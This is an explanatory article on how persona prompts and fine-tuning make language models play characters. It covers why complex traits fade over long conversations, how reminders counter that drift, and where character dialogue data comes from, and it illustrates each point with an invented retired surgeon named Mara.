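# Prompting and fine-tuning a language model to play a character, and why complex traits are hard for both

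## What it takes for a language model to play a character

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and hold conversations in the voice of a fictional, historical or newly invented person. Developers mainly get a model to do this by describing the character in the text the model receives before it answers, or by training the model further on text in which the character speaks and acts.

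*ArcANE* (2026), a study of whether models stay in character at the right time, lists interactive fiction, game characters, emotional companions and personalised assistants among the uses of character-playing models. *Character-LLM* (2023) adds simulated people, programs in which a model turns stored memories into believable everyday behaviour. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites industry figures from May 2025 that gave one service, Character.AI, over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters. The polite assistant that answers when nobody has asked for a character is arguably a character too, because of how developers build these models.

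### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, building a reply one token at a time. Developers create a base model through pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, in which they adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a vast body of text.

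Characters matter to that objective, even though it doesn't mention them, because people wrote most of the text, and what a person writes next depends on who the person is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story completed by a base model. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months. The story ends with David writing a lukewarm reference. To predict an ending like that, a model needs some working representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Predicting a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum also requires some representation of the people involved, and a model trained on enough such text can write in many different voices.

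The voice a language model continues in depends on the text so far. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how developers used this to turn base models into chatbots. Before the user's first message, they placed a hidden preamble laid out like a play script, with a short description of the chatbot and some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation was then what someone fitting that description would say.

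Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a part. They use the game of twenty questions as an example. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. This happens because the model never chose an object, and its answers only narrowed the set of possible ones. An easy fix is to have the model write the object down in hidden notes at the start. The same problem arises with any part of a character's past that hasn't been written. If nobody has told the model why a character left her hospital job, it will make up a reason when a user asks, and perhaps a different one in the next conversation.

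### How the assistant became the default

A base model is awkward to use as a product because it may continue a question with more questions. Early developers worked around this with prompts. Marks and colleagues mention one from 2021 that consisted of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Today developers rely mainly on post-training, which is all the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It has three common components.

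- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers collect example conversations with good replies and adjust the weights so that those replies become more probable. The objective is the one from pre-training, on far less text and with the text chosen for the purpose.
- **Preference training.** Here the examples come in pairs: two replies to the same message, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this straight from the pairs, without first building a separate model to score replies.
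- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score can come from people, from a second model that predicts people's ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data, and anyone with access to the weights can do it after the original company has finished. Changing every weight is expensive, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. Instead of adjusting them all, a LoRA of rank 16 trains two thin matrices with 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% as many. A developer can store a separate set of LoRA matrices for each character and swap between them.

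The other method, prompting, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the character lasts only as long as the prompt is present. A system prompt is a block of text at the start of the model's input, normally written by whoever runs the service. It developed from the hidden preamble of early chatbots. A system prompt that tells the model whom to play is called a persona prompt, and the description of the character in it is called the profile. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the prompt from the pattern of behaviour it elicits, which is useful because a model can fail to play the character it was asked to play. Persona prompting is a form of in-context learning, which *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines as adapting a model's behaviour through instructions or examples in the prompt without changing its parameters.

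Marks and colleagues favour the view that pre-training teaches a language model many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say they don't know how complete this account is, and in particular whether something outside the Assistant character also drives the model's behaviour.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that fit this account. The researchers had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They recorded the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the strongest direction ran from roles like the bard and the ghost to roles like the reviewer and the consultant. The default voice, the Assistant, sat almost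 at the consultant's end, as little as 0.03 from it on a scale where the most extreme roles mark 0 and 1. When the researchers used traits instead of roles, "calm" and "methodical" fell near the Assistant, and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" fell far away. One of the models also had a public base version, which showed nearly the same directions. This suggests that post-training placed the Assistant within a space that already existed.

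A model asked to play a character starts from the Assistant persona, and some characters differ from that persona more than others. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models to the Assistant only loosely, which helps explain why a few lines of prompt can make a model play a pirate. But even a loose tie can make some roles harder to play. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a character who is the user's enemy, a role the model plays worse the more helpful it is.

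### From five sentences to a biography

Research on the problem predates today's chatbots. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced PersonaChat, a set of 1,155 invented people, each described in at least five short sentences such as "I am very shy" or "I like to build model spaceships". Paid participants played these people in 10,907 conversations, and the small neural networks of the time predicted the next line better when they were given the description. Large language models could then play a character without special training. Wang and colleagues note that a ChatGPT user could ask for a British nobleman and get the manner at once, though the model tended to fall out of character in longer conversations or when the scene changed. From 2023, researchers also trained models on more detailed material; *Character-LLM* is an early example. The aim shifted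 from keeping a few facts consistent to making the model behave and decide as the character would.

PersonaChat shows that the short lists could give a speaker something to talk about. In the sample conversation that Zhang and colleagues print, one speaker has a wife who "does not like me anymore", has been to Mexico four times this year, hates Mexican food and likes Cheetos. The conversation mentions the Cheetos, but not the wife or why someone who hates the food keeps going back. *Crab* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fairly calls PersonaChat's attributes superficial, though two of this speaker's five sentences could be the start of a complex character. The list doesn't explain how its items bear on one another.

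### The layers of a character

Suppose a writer wants a model to play Mara, a retired surgeon with a dry wit. Mara is gentle with strangers. She cannot apologise to her estranged son, and when she owes an apology, she offers practical help instead.

That sketch already mixes several kinds of information: manner of speech (her dry delivery), facts (she is a retired surgeon), traits (wit and gentleness), and a relationship (her son). It says almost nothing about her values and goals, such as whether she wants her son back or only wants him to be all right, and nothing about what happened between them. A model that improvises will fill those gaps as it goes.

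Current profiles try to specify a character's details in advance. *AdaMARP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses seven headings: identity and appearance, personality, speaking style, abilities and interests, social and historical context, personal history, and relationships. It adds motivation separately for each scene. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) has fields for goals, morality and worldview, and splits social behaviour into what the character does in normal situations, in close relationships and in conflict. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) says the personal history should cover the formative events and turning points that shape how the character behaves now.

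Psychologists had reached a similar division for real people. McAdams (1995), in *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?*, describes three levels of knowledge about a person, using the example of Lynn, a writer met at a dinner party. The first level is traits: she is dominant, extraverted and a little anxious. Traits compare her with other people and hold more or less regardless of circumstances. McAdams defends them against critics who thought they existed mostly in the observer's mind. Averaged over many situations, traits predict behaviour fairly well, and they stay stable for years. But he calls traits alone a "psychology of the stranger". The second level covers goals, coping strategies and patterns tied to a time, place or role. For example, Lynn listens well one-on-one but badly in a group, and she drinks too much when she is angry with her husband in company. The third level is the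 life story, the account a person constructs of how the past led to the present.

A dispute about the second level matters for anyone writing a profile. The psychologists McCrae and Costa held that the patterns at this level derive from traits interacting with circumstances. If so, a good list of traits plus a description of the scene should be enough, at least in principle, to work out what a character will do. McAdams thought this claim premature and pointed to a study in which people's personal goals did not line up with the five standard trait dimensions. Thirty years later, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) still organises its review by McAdams's three layers and puts "if… then…" patterns in the second. It adds that the best-known theory of those patterns lacks solid empirical support and that the life-story layer is the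 least researched. The layers are a sensible checklist for describing somebody but a weaker theory of what produces the behaviour.

### Simple and complex traits

Mara's dry wit is a simple trait because a reader can recognise it in almost any single reply. Sarcasm, a dialect and a fondness for nautical metaphors are also simple traits. How a character expresses a complex trait depends on the situation, on a conflict with another trait or on the character's past, so one reply cannot show it.

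Suppose Mara's son reminds her of a birthday she missed, and she asks whether he has had the boiler looked at. On its own, that reply could come from a cold woman, a distracted one, or a model that has lost track of the conversation. A reader can recognize it as in character only after seeing Mara sit patiently with a frightened stranger and answer her son this way before. Part of the trait is also something she never says, and a single reply can't show that she never says it.

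Literary critics have long made a related distinction between whole characters. E. M. Forster called them flat when a single idea or quality defines them and round when they have several dimensions and can surprise the reader. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found those terms too vague to measure and used a later scheme of eight opposed pairs. In that scheme, a complex character has several traits or motives, sometimes conflicting, and a simple one has one or very few. The scheme rightly scores coherence separately, because complexity is easy to confuse with inconsistency. If Mara apologises to her son on Tuesday for no reason and refuses again on Wednesday, she hasn't become more complex. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which applies this requirement to language models, someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and remain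 one persona, provided that persona and situation together predict the behaviour.

The line between simple and complex is not sharp. When Brei and colleagues had literary experts label 100 short stories on all eight pairs, agreement was a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so trained readers differ fairly often on these labels. The same word can also describe a simple or a complex trait, depending on the profile. If Mara jokes with everybody, her wit is simple. If she jokes only when she is frightened, her wit is complex, and a model that has her joking over breakfast gets the character wrong even if the voice sounds right.

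## How a persona prompt works and where it weakens

A persona prompt reaches the model as ordinary text. Before each reply, the chat program joins the system prompt, all the earlier messages and the user's latest message into a single sequence of tokens, and the model continues it. Call the system prompt s, the user's messages a₁, a₂ and so on, and Mara's replies b₁, b₂ and so on. The model then draws each token of her third reply from

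P(next token | s, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, the part of b₃ written so far).

The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the program has to send the whole sequence again, with two more messages at the end, to get her fourth reply.

The profile influences each new token through attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier text. For every new token, each of the model's attention heads assigns a weight to every earlier token. The weights add up to 1, and the head mixes information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. A line about Mara's son can affect her thirtieth reply directly, if some heads still give that line weight, or indirectly, through the earlier replies it shaped.

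### Choosing among patterns the model already has

Li, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *ChatHaruhi*, describe a system for playing characters from anime, novels and television, and they write the basic case as a formula. The reply of a character R to a question q is

a = argmax P(a′ | R, q, Θ),

the most probable reply given the character, the question and the model's weights Θ. If the model has read a great deal about R, the name alone makes a whole manner of speaking more probable. If it has read almost nothing, the name does little.

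More text in the prompt can partly make up for that. ChatGPT had little information about Li Yunlong, a military commander in a Chinese television drama, but imitated him well once Li and colleagues put scenes from the script into the prompt. A prompt can therefore supply new facts and lines to copy, but the model still needs some existing way to turn those facts into behaviour. For example, the instruction "She offers practical help when she owes an apology" works because the training text contains many people who do something similar, and the instruction makes the model more likely to talk like them.

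A prompt alone may not be enough to make a model play a character fully, even when the model is capable of it. Lu and colleagues told the model Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. They then kept the prompt but steered the model away from its default Assistant persona using activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations while it writes. This time the model answered that it was born in São Paulo. The weights were the same both times, so the model could already play an economist with a birthplace before it was steered.

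### From one line to retrieved scenes

The simplest persona prompt is a line or two long. Li and colleagues quote one that users shared in 2023, which begins "I want you to act like {character} from {series}" and then demands all of the character's knowledge. They list three weaknesses: the prompt relies on whatever the model remembers about the character, the demand for "all of the knowledge" is too vague to keep the model from inventing facts, and the model's own style still shows in its replies.

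A structured profile adds a description of the character. In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) built profiles for 100 characters from film and television scripts and compared three templates for using them.

- **Custom instruction.** The system prompt holds a description of the character, some catchphrases and an order to speak like that person. It contains no sample dialogue.
- **Examples in a block.** The prompt also contains sample questions with the character's answers, as one stretch of text.
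- **Examples as past turns.** The same pairs go into the conversation history. A marker that opens the user's turn precedes each question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn precedes each answer, so the character seems to have been talking for a while already.

The examples were the five pairs of lines that BM25, a keyword-matching formula, ranked closest to the user's message. GPT models acting as judges preferred the version with the examples laid out as past turns. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they think made the models better at following a dialogue history and worse at learning from a block of examples.

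ChatHaruhi went further and retrieved whole scenes. Its prompt combined the instruction, the retrieved scenes, the conversation so far and the new question. To choose the scenes, software turned each stored scene and the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picked the scenes whose embeddings were closest to the question's. With GPT-3.5, the scenes could take up 1,500 tokens. The conversation history could take up 1,200, enough for six to ten rounds before the oldest messages were dropped. The instruction asked the model to reuse original lines, because chat models tended to avoid repeating anything already in the prompt.

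Retrieval by similarity finds scenes on the same topic. This helps with facts and phrasing, but it is less suited to a trait that shows up across many topics. If Mara's son brings up a birthday, the search returns scenes about birthdays, when the useful one may be the afternoon she repaired his car after a quarrel. Li and colleagues found a related limit when their chatbot played Wang Duoyu, a film character who must hide that he has to spend a fortune within a month. The chatbot could not keep the secret well. Putting the secret in the prompt makes it available for every reply, including replies where the character should hide it.

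Current templates combine most of these elements. Gan, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed one for game characters at the Chinese company Kuaishou because character writers' prompts varied widely in quality (*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*). It has sections for identity and past, speaking style, personality traits, the relationship with the player, specific behavioural patterns, the limits of what the character knows and can do, and sample dialogue. Two of these go beyond the 2023 formats. The relationship section lets a character use a nickname with a friend and stay formal with a stranger. The behavioural patterns specify how the character reacts when the player mentions certain things. Some researchers write entire profiles as rules of this kind. Layout seems to matter less than content, since format and the character's fame make little difference once profiles are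 detailed.

### Mara in one line and in a profile

A one-line prompt for Mara might be "You are Mara, a retired surgeon with a dry wit." This gives the model her name, profession and tone, which is enough to produce a passable retired surgeon, but it includes nothing about her son. If a user plays the son and mentions a missed birthday, the model will probably write a dry joke followed by an apology, because a witty, decent person would usually respond that way, and so would the default Assistant.

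A short profile on the lines of the 2026 template might read:

> **Identity:** Mara is a 70-year-old retired surgeon who lives alone.
>
> **Past:** She worked long hours while her son Tom was growing up and missed most of his birthdays. They have barely spoken for four years.
>
> **Speaking style:** She uses short sentences and dry jokes, and no endearments.
>
> **Personality:** She is proud, and she is gentle and patient with strangers.
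>
> **Relationship with the user:** The user is Tom. She wants him back in her life and has never told him so.
>
> **Behavioural pattern:** When she owes Tom an apology, she offers practical help instead.
>
> **Limits:** She knows nothing about Tom's present job or friends.
>
> **Example:** When Tom mentions a birthday she missed, she says, "Have you had the boiler looked at?"

This profile adds a goal for her, a reason for Tom's anger and an instruction for when an apology is due. The model still has to fill in what she does when Tom answers that the boiler is fine, or after he has turned down a third offer of help. The profile also doesn't specify whether she notices what she is doing, or whether she would apologise if he were seriously ill. Like the PersonaChat lists, it doesn't connect her gentleness with strangers to her silence with her son.

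The sample line risks turning a complex trait into a catchphrase. In ChatHaruhi, Li and colleagues found the output very sensitive to the personality notes at the end of the instruction, and verbal tics that they added there turned up in the replies. A model given one example of Mara's evasion may similarly ask about the boiler in every conversation.

### Why the character fades

Even a good profile tends to have less effect as a conversation gets longer, a problem researchers call drift. A scoring guide in *DynSess* (2026), a framework for testing role-play over whole sessions, describes the usual symptom as a character that fits the profile early on, then slides into "a generic AI tone".

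Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made one of the first careful measurements of the problem in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds, including characters, languages, answer formats and facts to remember. Two copies of the same model, each with its own prompt, then talked for eight rounds. For each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program, without adding the test to the conversation. For "Always reply in French", the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. For a character who always responds with joy, the test question was about a most disappointing experience.

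Across 200 eight-round conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, followed its prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages. The prompts mostly described simple traits.

A persona prompt may weaken because the profile has to share each head's attention with a growing conversation. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 300-token profile would get half of it when the whole sequence was 600 tokens long and 5% at 6,000 tokens. Li and colleagues tracked the profile's actual share in one attention head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The share fell in steps, staying almost level while the model was writing a reply and dropping sharply from one turn to the next, after the partner had spoken.

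Their explanation is geometric. The network represents each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They prove, for a simplified network, that the tokens a model generates from a prompt stay within roughly the same narrow cone of directions as the prompt. Text from someone else adds new directions and widens the cone, so the prompt's directions make up less of it.

The measurements show only that attention to the prompt and obedience to it fall together. To test whether attention affects obedience, Li and colleagues artificially raised the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. When k is one half, a 10% share becomes about 32%. The model then followed its prompt better, so attention plausibly contributes to obedience, but the stronger settings also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A later paper, *Instruction Following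 by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models*, describes the problem more generally as a competition between rules from the instructions and rules the model infers from the rest of the context.

Larger and newer models still drift. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models by having pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions. The larger models changed more during the conversation, and giving them a persona did not reliably help.

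Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day over 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. After every four turns, LLM judges that had not seen the profile rated 18 symptoms, for a maximum score of 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, by which point readers would hardly have recognised the student's ADHD. The subject matter may explain part of the fall, since a student has little occasion to seem distracted in four turns about something calm. But it can't explain all of it, because the score was much higher when the researchers intervened in otherwise identical conversations.

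Not every measurement shows a decline. In *ANIMASK* (2026), characters with an explicit profile averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 on knowledge, relationships and traits throughout a story, and their scores did not typically fall. The difference may partly be due to how researchers test for drift. *SPASM* (2026) asks the character about its concerns, emotions and motivation at intervals and measures how far its answers have moved from its first ones. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models kept answering direct questions in character even as the character faded from their behaviour in open conversation. If that holds generally, Mara could apologise to her son in turn thirty-eight and still explain in turn forty that she finds it hard to apologise to him.

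### Where the model drifts to

The evidence only partly supports the idea that every character returns to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues tracked how Assistant-like a model was in each reply using an "Assistant Axis", which is close to the bard-to-consultant direction they had found among the roles. They assigned the model no character and had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation.

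The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. So models drift out of the default persona too, even though characters supposedly return to it.

The user's most recent message was the best predictor of the next reply's position. A statistical model based on that message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the language model moved from its previous reply. The language model stayed in its Assistant persona when users asked for a checklist or a technical explanation. Emotional confessions and demands that it describe its inner life moved it away from that persona.

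This suggests that how Mara drifts depends on the conversation. If Tom asks her how to look after a healing wound, the model may slip into the Assistant's voice and answer with a tidy list. If he breaks down and tells her how lonely he was as a child, the model will probably move away from the Assistant, but not necessarily towards Mara. It could just as well start playing a tearful mother from some other story.

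Lu and colleagues also found a way to keep a model near its default persona. Their method, "activation capping," sets a minimum position on the axis. Whenever the activations fall below it, the program adds just enough of the Assistant direction to bring them back to the minimum. This cut harmful replies to manipulative role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on general ability tests. But playing a character like Mara requires moving away from the Assistant, which capping would make harder.

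Models also differ in the style and content they drift towards during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes these end points as "attractors", a term from the study of dynamical systems for a state that a system settles into from many starting points. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, assigning each speaker a side. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a style and content peculiar to that model, whatever the topic. The same happened when they assigned no sides, so the debate format wasn't the cause.

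In debates between different models, each model filled in a questionnaire about its position after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral from whichever side they started on, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes switched to supporting it. Grok kept its assigned position. Several models couldn't hold an assigned opinion for 20 turns, even though an opinion is much simpler than a personality.

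The length of the text alone matters less than one might expect. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real working sessions with coding agents, some of them thousands of steps long. They copied the state of a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and compared its answer with one given after the same amount of meaningless filler text. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model denied having preferences after the filler, but named Python and gave reasons after hours of real work.

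On a 0-to-3 scale of Assistant-like manner, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after one such real session than after the filler. The gap was often present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterward. It also remained after compaction, in which the program replaces a long history with a summary. As in the 2024 measurements, meaningful text from the conversation had a larger effect than the number of tokens alone. Ding and colleagues studied the default persona rather than an assigned character, but their result is evidence that dilution isn't the whole explanation of drift.

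### Sending the profile again

Since the prompt loses influence as other text accumulates, the simplest remedy is to repeat it. In 2024 experiments, Li and colleagues repeated the system prompt before each user message with an adjustable probability of up to 100%. This worked well and helped most in the later rounds, where drift was worst. It also used up a large part of the context window, the maximum text a model can take in. A 500-token profile repeated before 40 messages takes up 20,000 tokens.

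Leins and colleagues avoided that cost by inserting the reminder for a single reply and then deleting it. They compared three kinds of reminder.

| Reminder | Final score (start: 26–27) | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The full profile again | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| A correction written for the behaviour that had faded | 18.9 | 87% |

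The study inserted the full profile three times on a fixed schedule, or up to five times when a monitor detected drift. Neither timing was clearly better overall. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points on average over stretches with a fresh copy and fell by 5.2 over stretches without one, although the second figure includes the early decline before any reminder. The effect of a reminder evidently wears off fast. Sending the profile before every reply might therefore work better, but the study didn't test this, and five scheduled copies preserved only slightly more of the character than three.

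The targeted correction did far better. A separate model compared each symptom's latest rating with its ratings from the first four turns, then wrote two to four sentences about what was missing. For Mara, the note might read: "You have apologised to Tom twice. You would offer to drive him to the airport." The 87% probably overstates the method's success somewhat, because the same ratings guided the corrections and measured the result. The method also keeps the character as she was in the opening turns, so if the model portrayed the profile wrongly from the start, the corrections will preserve the error.

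The position of a reminder appears to matter too. Gan and colleagues report that a temporary message just before a simulated user's turn controlled that user's behaviour better than a change to the original system prompt. They attribute this to the message being closer to the words the model was about to write. Ding and colleagues restored the default manner of nearly all the models they tried with one short scripted exchange that contained an identity reminder and a sample answer. Their control exchanges suggest that the identity reminder mattered less than the recent example of the right tone.

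### What a persona does to other instructions

A persona prompt also changes how a model carries out the rest of the prompt. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real conversations in which users gave a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and a task. They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in the role, and added the same checkable rules to both, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models answered both versions and continued the conversation for three to five turns with a simulated user.

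The role often made the answers more expert. In one case, the words "as a data scientist" turned a generic plan for predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries into one that included a warning about giving fluids to patients at risk of brain swelling. Scores for expert depth rose in seven of the eight models, by almost 20 points out of 100 in the smallest Qwen model, 8 in GPT-5.4 and 1 in Llama 3.3 70B. They fell by 0.2 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall gain remained after the researchers adjusted for the role-play answers being longer, and three human raters agreed well with the LLM judge on this measure.

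Strict instruction-following fell in all eight models, by between 17 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 30 points (Llama 3.3 70B). A program checked the answers, so neither a judge's taste nor length can explain the result. The drop was largest for rules about what the body of the answer may contain and smaller for rules about its outer format. Ji and colleagues don't establish why. One possibility is that a model playing a role, such as a cardiologist, follows the habits of that role where they conflict with the user's rules.

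These were professions, not fictional people, so the effect may differ in size for characters. But much of a character profile consists of rules about content, such as "Mara does not apologise to Tom". The rest of Mara's profile describes her as gentle and wanting him back, which makes an apology more likely.

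## How fine-tuning on character dialogue works

Fine-tuning trains the model on lines that Mara has already said, or that someone has written for her, adjusting its weights until it is likely to produce them. With a persona prompt, the model must instead infer what Mara would say from a description of her.

### From a conversation to new weights

Developers first collect or generate conversations in which the character speaks. They pair each of the character's replies with everything that came before it, adjust the weights to make those replies more probable, and try the result on new conversations. The adjustment is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the loss

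L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | profile, history, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the character's reply, and the history is the conversation up to that point. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 0.02 adds 3.9. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates small changes to the weights that would lower the total loss, then applies them.

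Only the character's own words count towards the training loss. In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the scene, the profiles and the other characters' lines into the input and trained the model on one character's messages. They then reused the conversation to train the model on each of the other characters.

A training example for Mara might look like this:

| Part | Content | Counts in the loss |
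|---|---|---|
| Profile | Mara is a retired surgeon with a dry wit. She is gentle with strangers. When she owes her son Tom an apology, she offers practical help instead. | No |
| Scene | Tom has come to collect some boxes. His car is outside. | No |
| History | Tom has just told her that he waited up on his tenth birthday and she never came home. | No |
| Reply | "Those tyres are older than the grudge. Leave me the keys and I'll have them changed by Friday." | Yes |

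Before training, the model might give "I'm", the start of "I'm so sorry", a probability of 0.6 as the first word, and "Those" a probability of 0.001. Training pushes "Those" up and pushes each alternative down in proportion to its probability, so "I'm" is pushed down the most. One example can therefore teach the model that Mara doesn't apologise, at least when Tom brings up a birthday.

The example also teaches the model to use short sentences, make a joke and leave out endearments, as nearly all of Mara's lines will. Her evasion appears only in a rare kind of reply and depends on the first few words. Later words teach little about it, since "keys" is almost certain after "Leave me the". The loss weights all these tokens equally. If one in fifty of Mara's lines answers a reproach, the model gets fifty examples of her tone for each example of how she avoids an apology.

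The reply doesn't show why she changes the subject, since a mother who wasn't listening could say the same thing. A second example, in which Mara dents a neighbour's fence and apologises at once, could help narrow down the reason. In a third, she could dent Tom's fence and offer to mend it. From those two examples, the model could learn that her response depends on who she is talking to rather than on the topic. Whether a dataset contains such contrasts depends on where the dialogue came from.

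The loss on unseen replies is a poor guide to how well a model plays its character. *Character-LLM* reports going through the training data ten times and letting the model overfit, which means that it learned the examples so closely that its predictions of unseen text got worse. In preliminary experiments, the lines it wrote still got better. Developers therefore mostly test the trained model by having it hold new conversations, which people or an LLM judge then rate.

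### Where the dialogue comes from

Scripts and novels are the obvious source of dialogue for fine-tuning. For ChatHaruhi in 2023, Li and colleagues collected 22,752 original exchanges for 32 characters. Some characters had too few lines to train on, so the researchers generated another 31,974 dialogues. Language models wrote questions, and a large chatbot answered them using a prompt that contained the character's description and retrieved scenes. Li and colleagues then trained ChatGLM2-6B, a small open model, on all 54,726 dialogues, so more than half of its training data came from prompting a larger model. They published sample replies but no scores, so it is hard to say how much the training helped.

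*Character-LLM*, from the same year, used biographies. A program split each character's Wikipedia article into pieces, and GPT-3.5 listed scenes that probably took place in each period of the character's life. GPT-3.5 then expanded every scene into a script with dialogue and the main character's private thoughts. Nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort, got 1,400 to 2,200 scenes each, with an average of about 750,000 words per character. A Wikipedia article is far shorter, so GPT-3.5 made up most of the detail.

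The researchers interviewed the trained models and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers. The models beat two prompted models of the same size on personality, memory, stability and avoiding knowledge the character shouldn't have, and roughly matched the much larger ChatGPT. The trained models struggled to reflect the characters' values. The researchers suspected that short answers gave GPT-3.5 less evidence to judge. Another possible reason is that training on scenes from a character's life may teach a model what happened to the character better than what the character cared about.

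Ditto (2024) trained a model on its own role-play instead of on scripts. In their comparison of datasets, Wang and colleagues list 4,002 characters and 7,186 conversations for it, fewer than two per character. Generated dialogue costs little and can cover any character. But a model can only demonstrate characters as it already plays them, so if it tends to make Mara apologise, its examples will have her apologising. Wang and colleagues object that such data loses fidelity to the original work, and Chen and colleagues warn that people have to check it for biases and uneven quality. Developers can instead pay people to play a character from a profile, but this is expensive on a large scale.

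Answers to a personality test could also serve as training data, since they state a disposition outright, which dialogue rarely does. But training a model to have Mara agree that she finds it hard to apologise teaches it to describe her. As with drift, a model that can describe her may not behave like her.

A different problem with dialogue from novels is that a profile usually sums up a whole book, while one scene shows only part of the person. In *BEYOND DIALOGUE*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) sampled 800 scenes from a Harry Potter dataset and found that the dialogue failed to match the profile in about 70% of them. In their example, the profile describes Hermione as bookish, verbose, encouraging and bossy, but her lines are only bookish and encouraging. Training on that pair teaches the model to ignore the other two traits.

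Yu and colleagues extracted 3,552 dialogues from 123 novels and scripts and had GPT-4o identify which traits each one showed, and in which lines. They then edited the character's profile for each scene to match those traits. They also turned the identification into extra training tasks, such as finding the sentences that reflect Hermione's speaking style. The open model Qwen2-7B's average score for following the profile, out of 100, was 78.0 before training, 78.3 after training on dialogue with unmatched profiles, 79.4 with matched profiles, and 80.8 with the extra tasks. These gains are small, and the test probably overstates them, since GPT-4o also did the judging and the judging tasks were the same as the extra training tasks.

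Matching can remove part of a character like Mara. Her gentleness with strangers won't show in a conversation with Tom, so the edited profile may leave it out, and the model is then never trained on both sides of her together. The trait "never apologises to Tom" is even harder to keep, because GPT-4o can't point to any single line that shows it.

In 2025, CoSER made more authentic dialogue available. Wang and colleagues took 771 books from a Goodreads list of readers' favourites and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract 29,798 conversations involving 17,966 characters. The spoken words come from the books. Each message can also include actions and private thoughts, some of which Claude inferred from the context. The input may also include what a character wants in the scene. The researchers varied which of these elements they included so that the models could handle different prompts.

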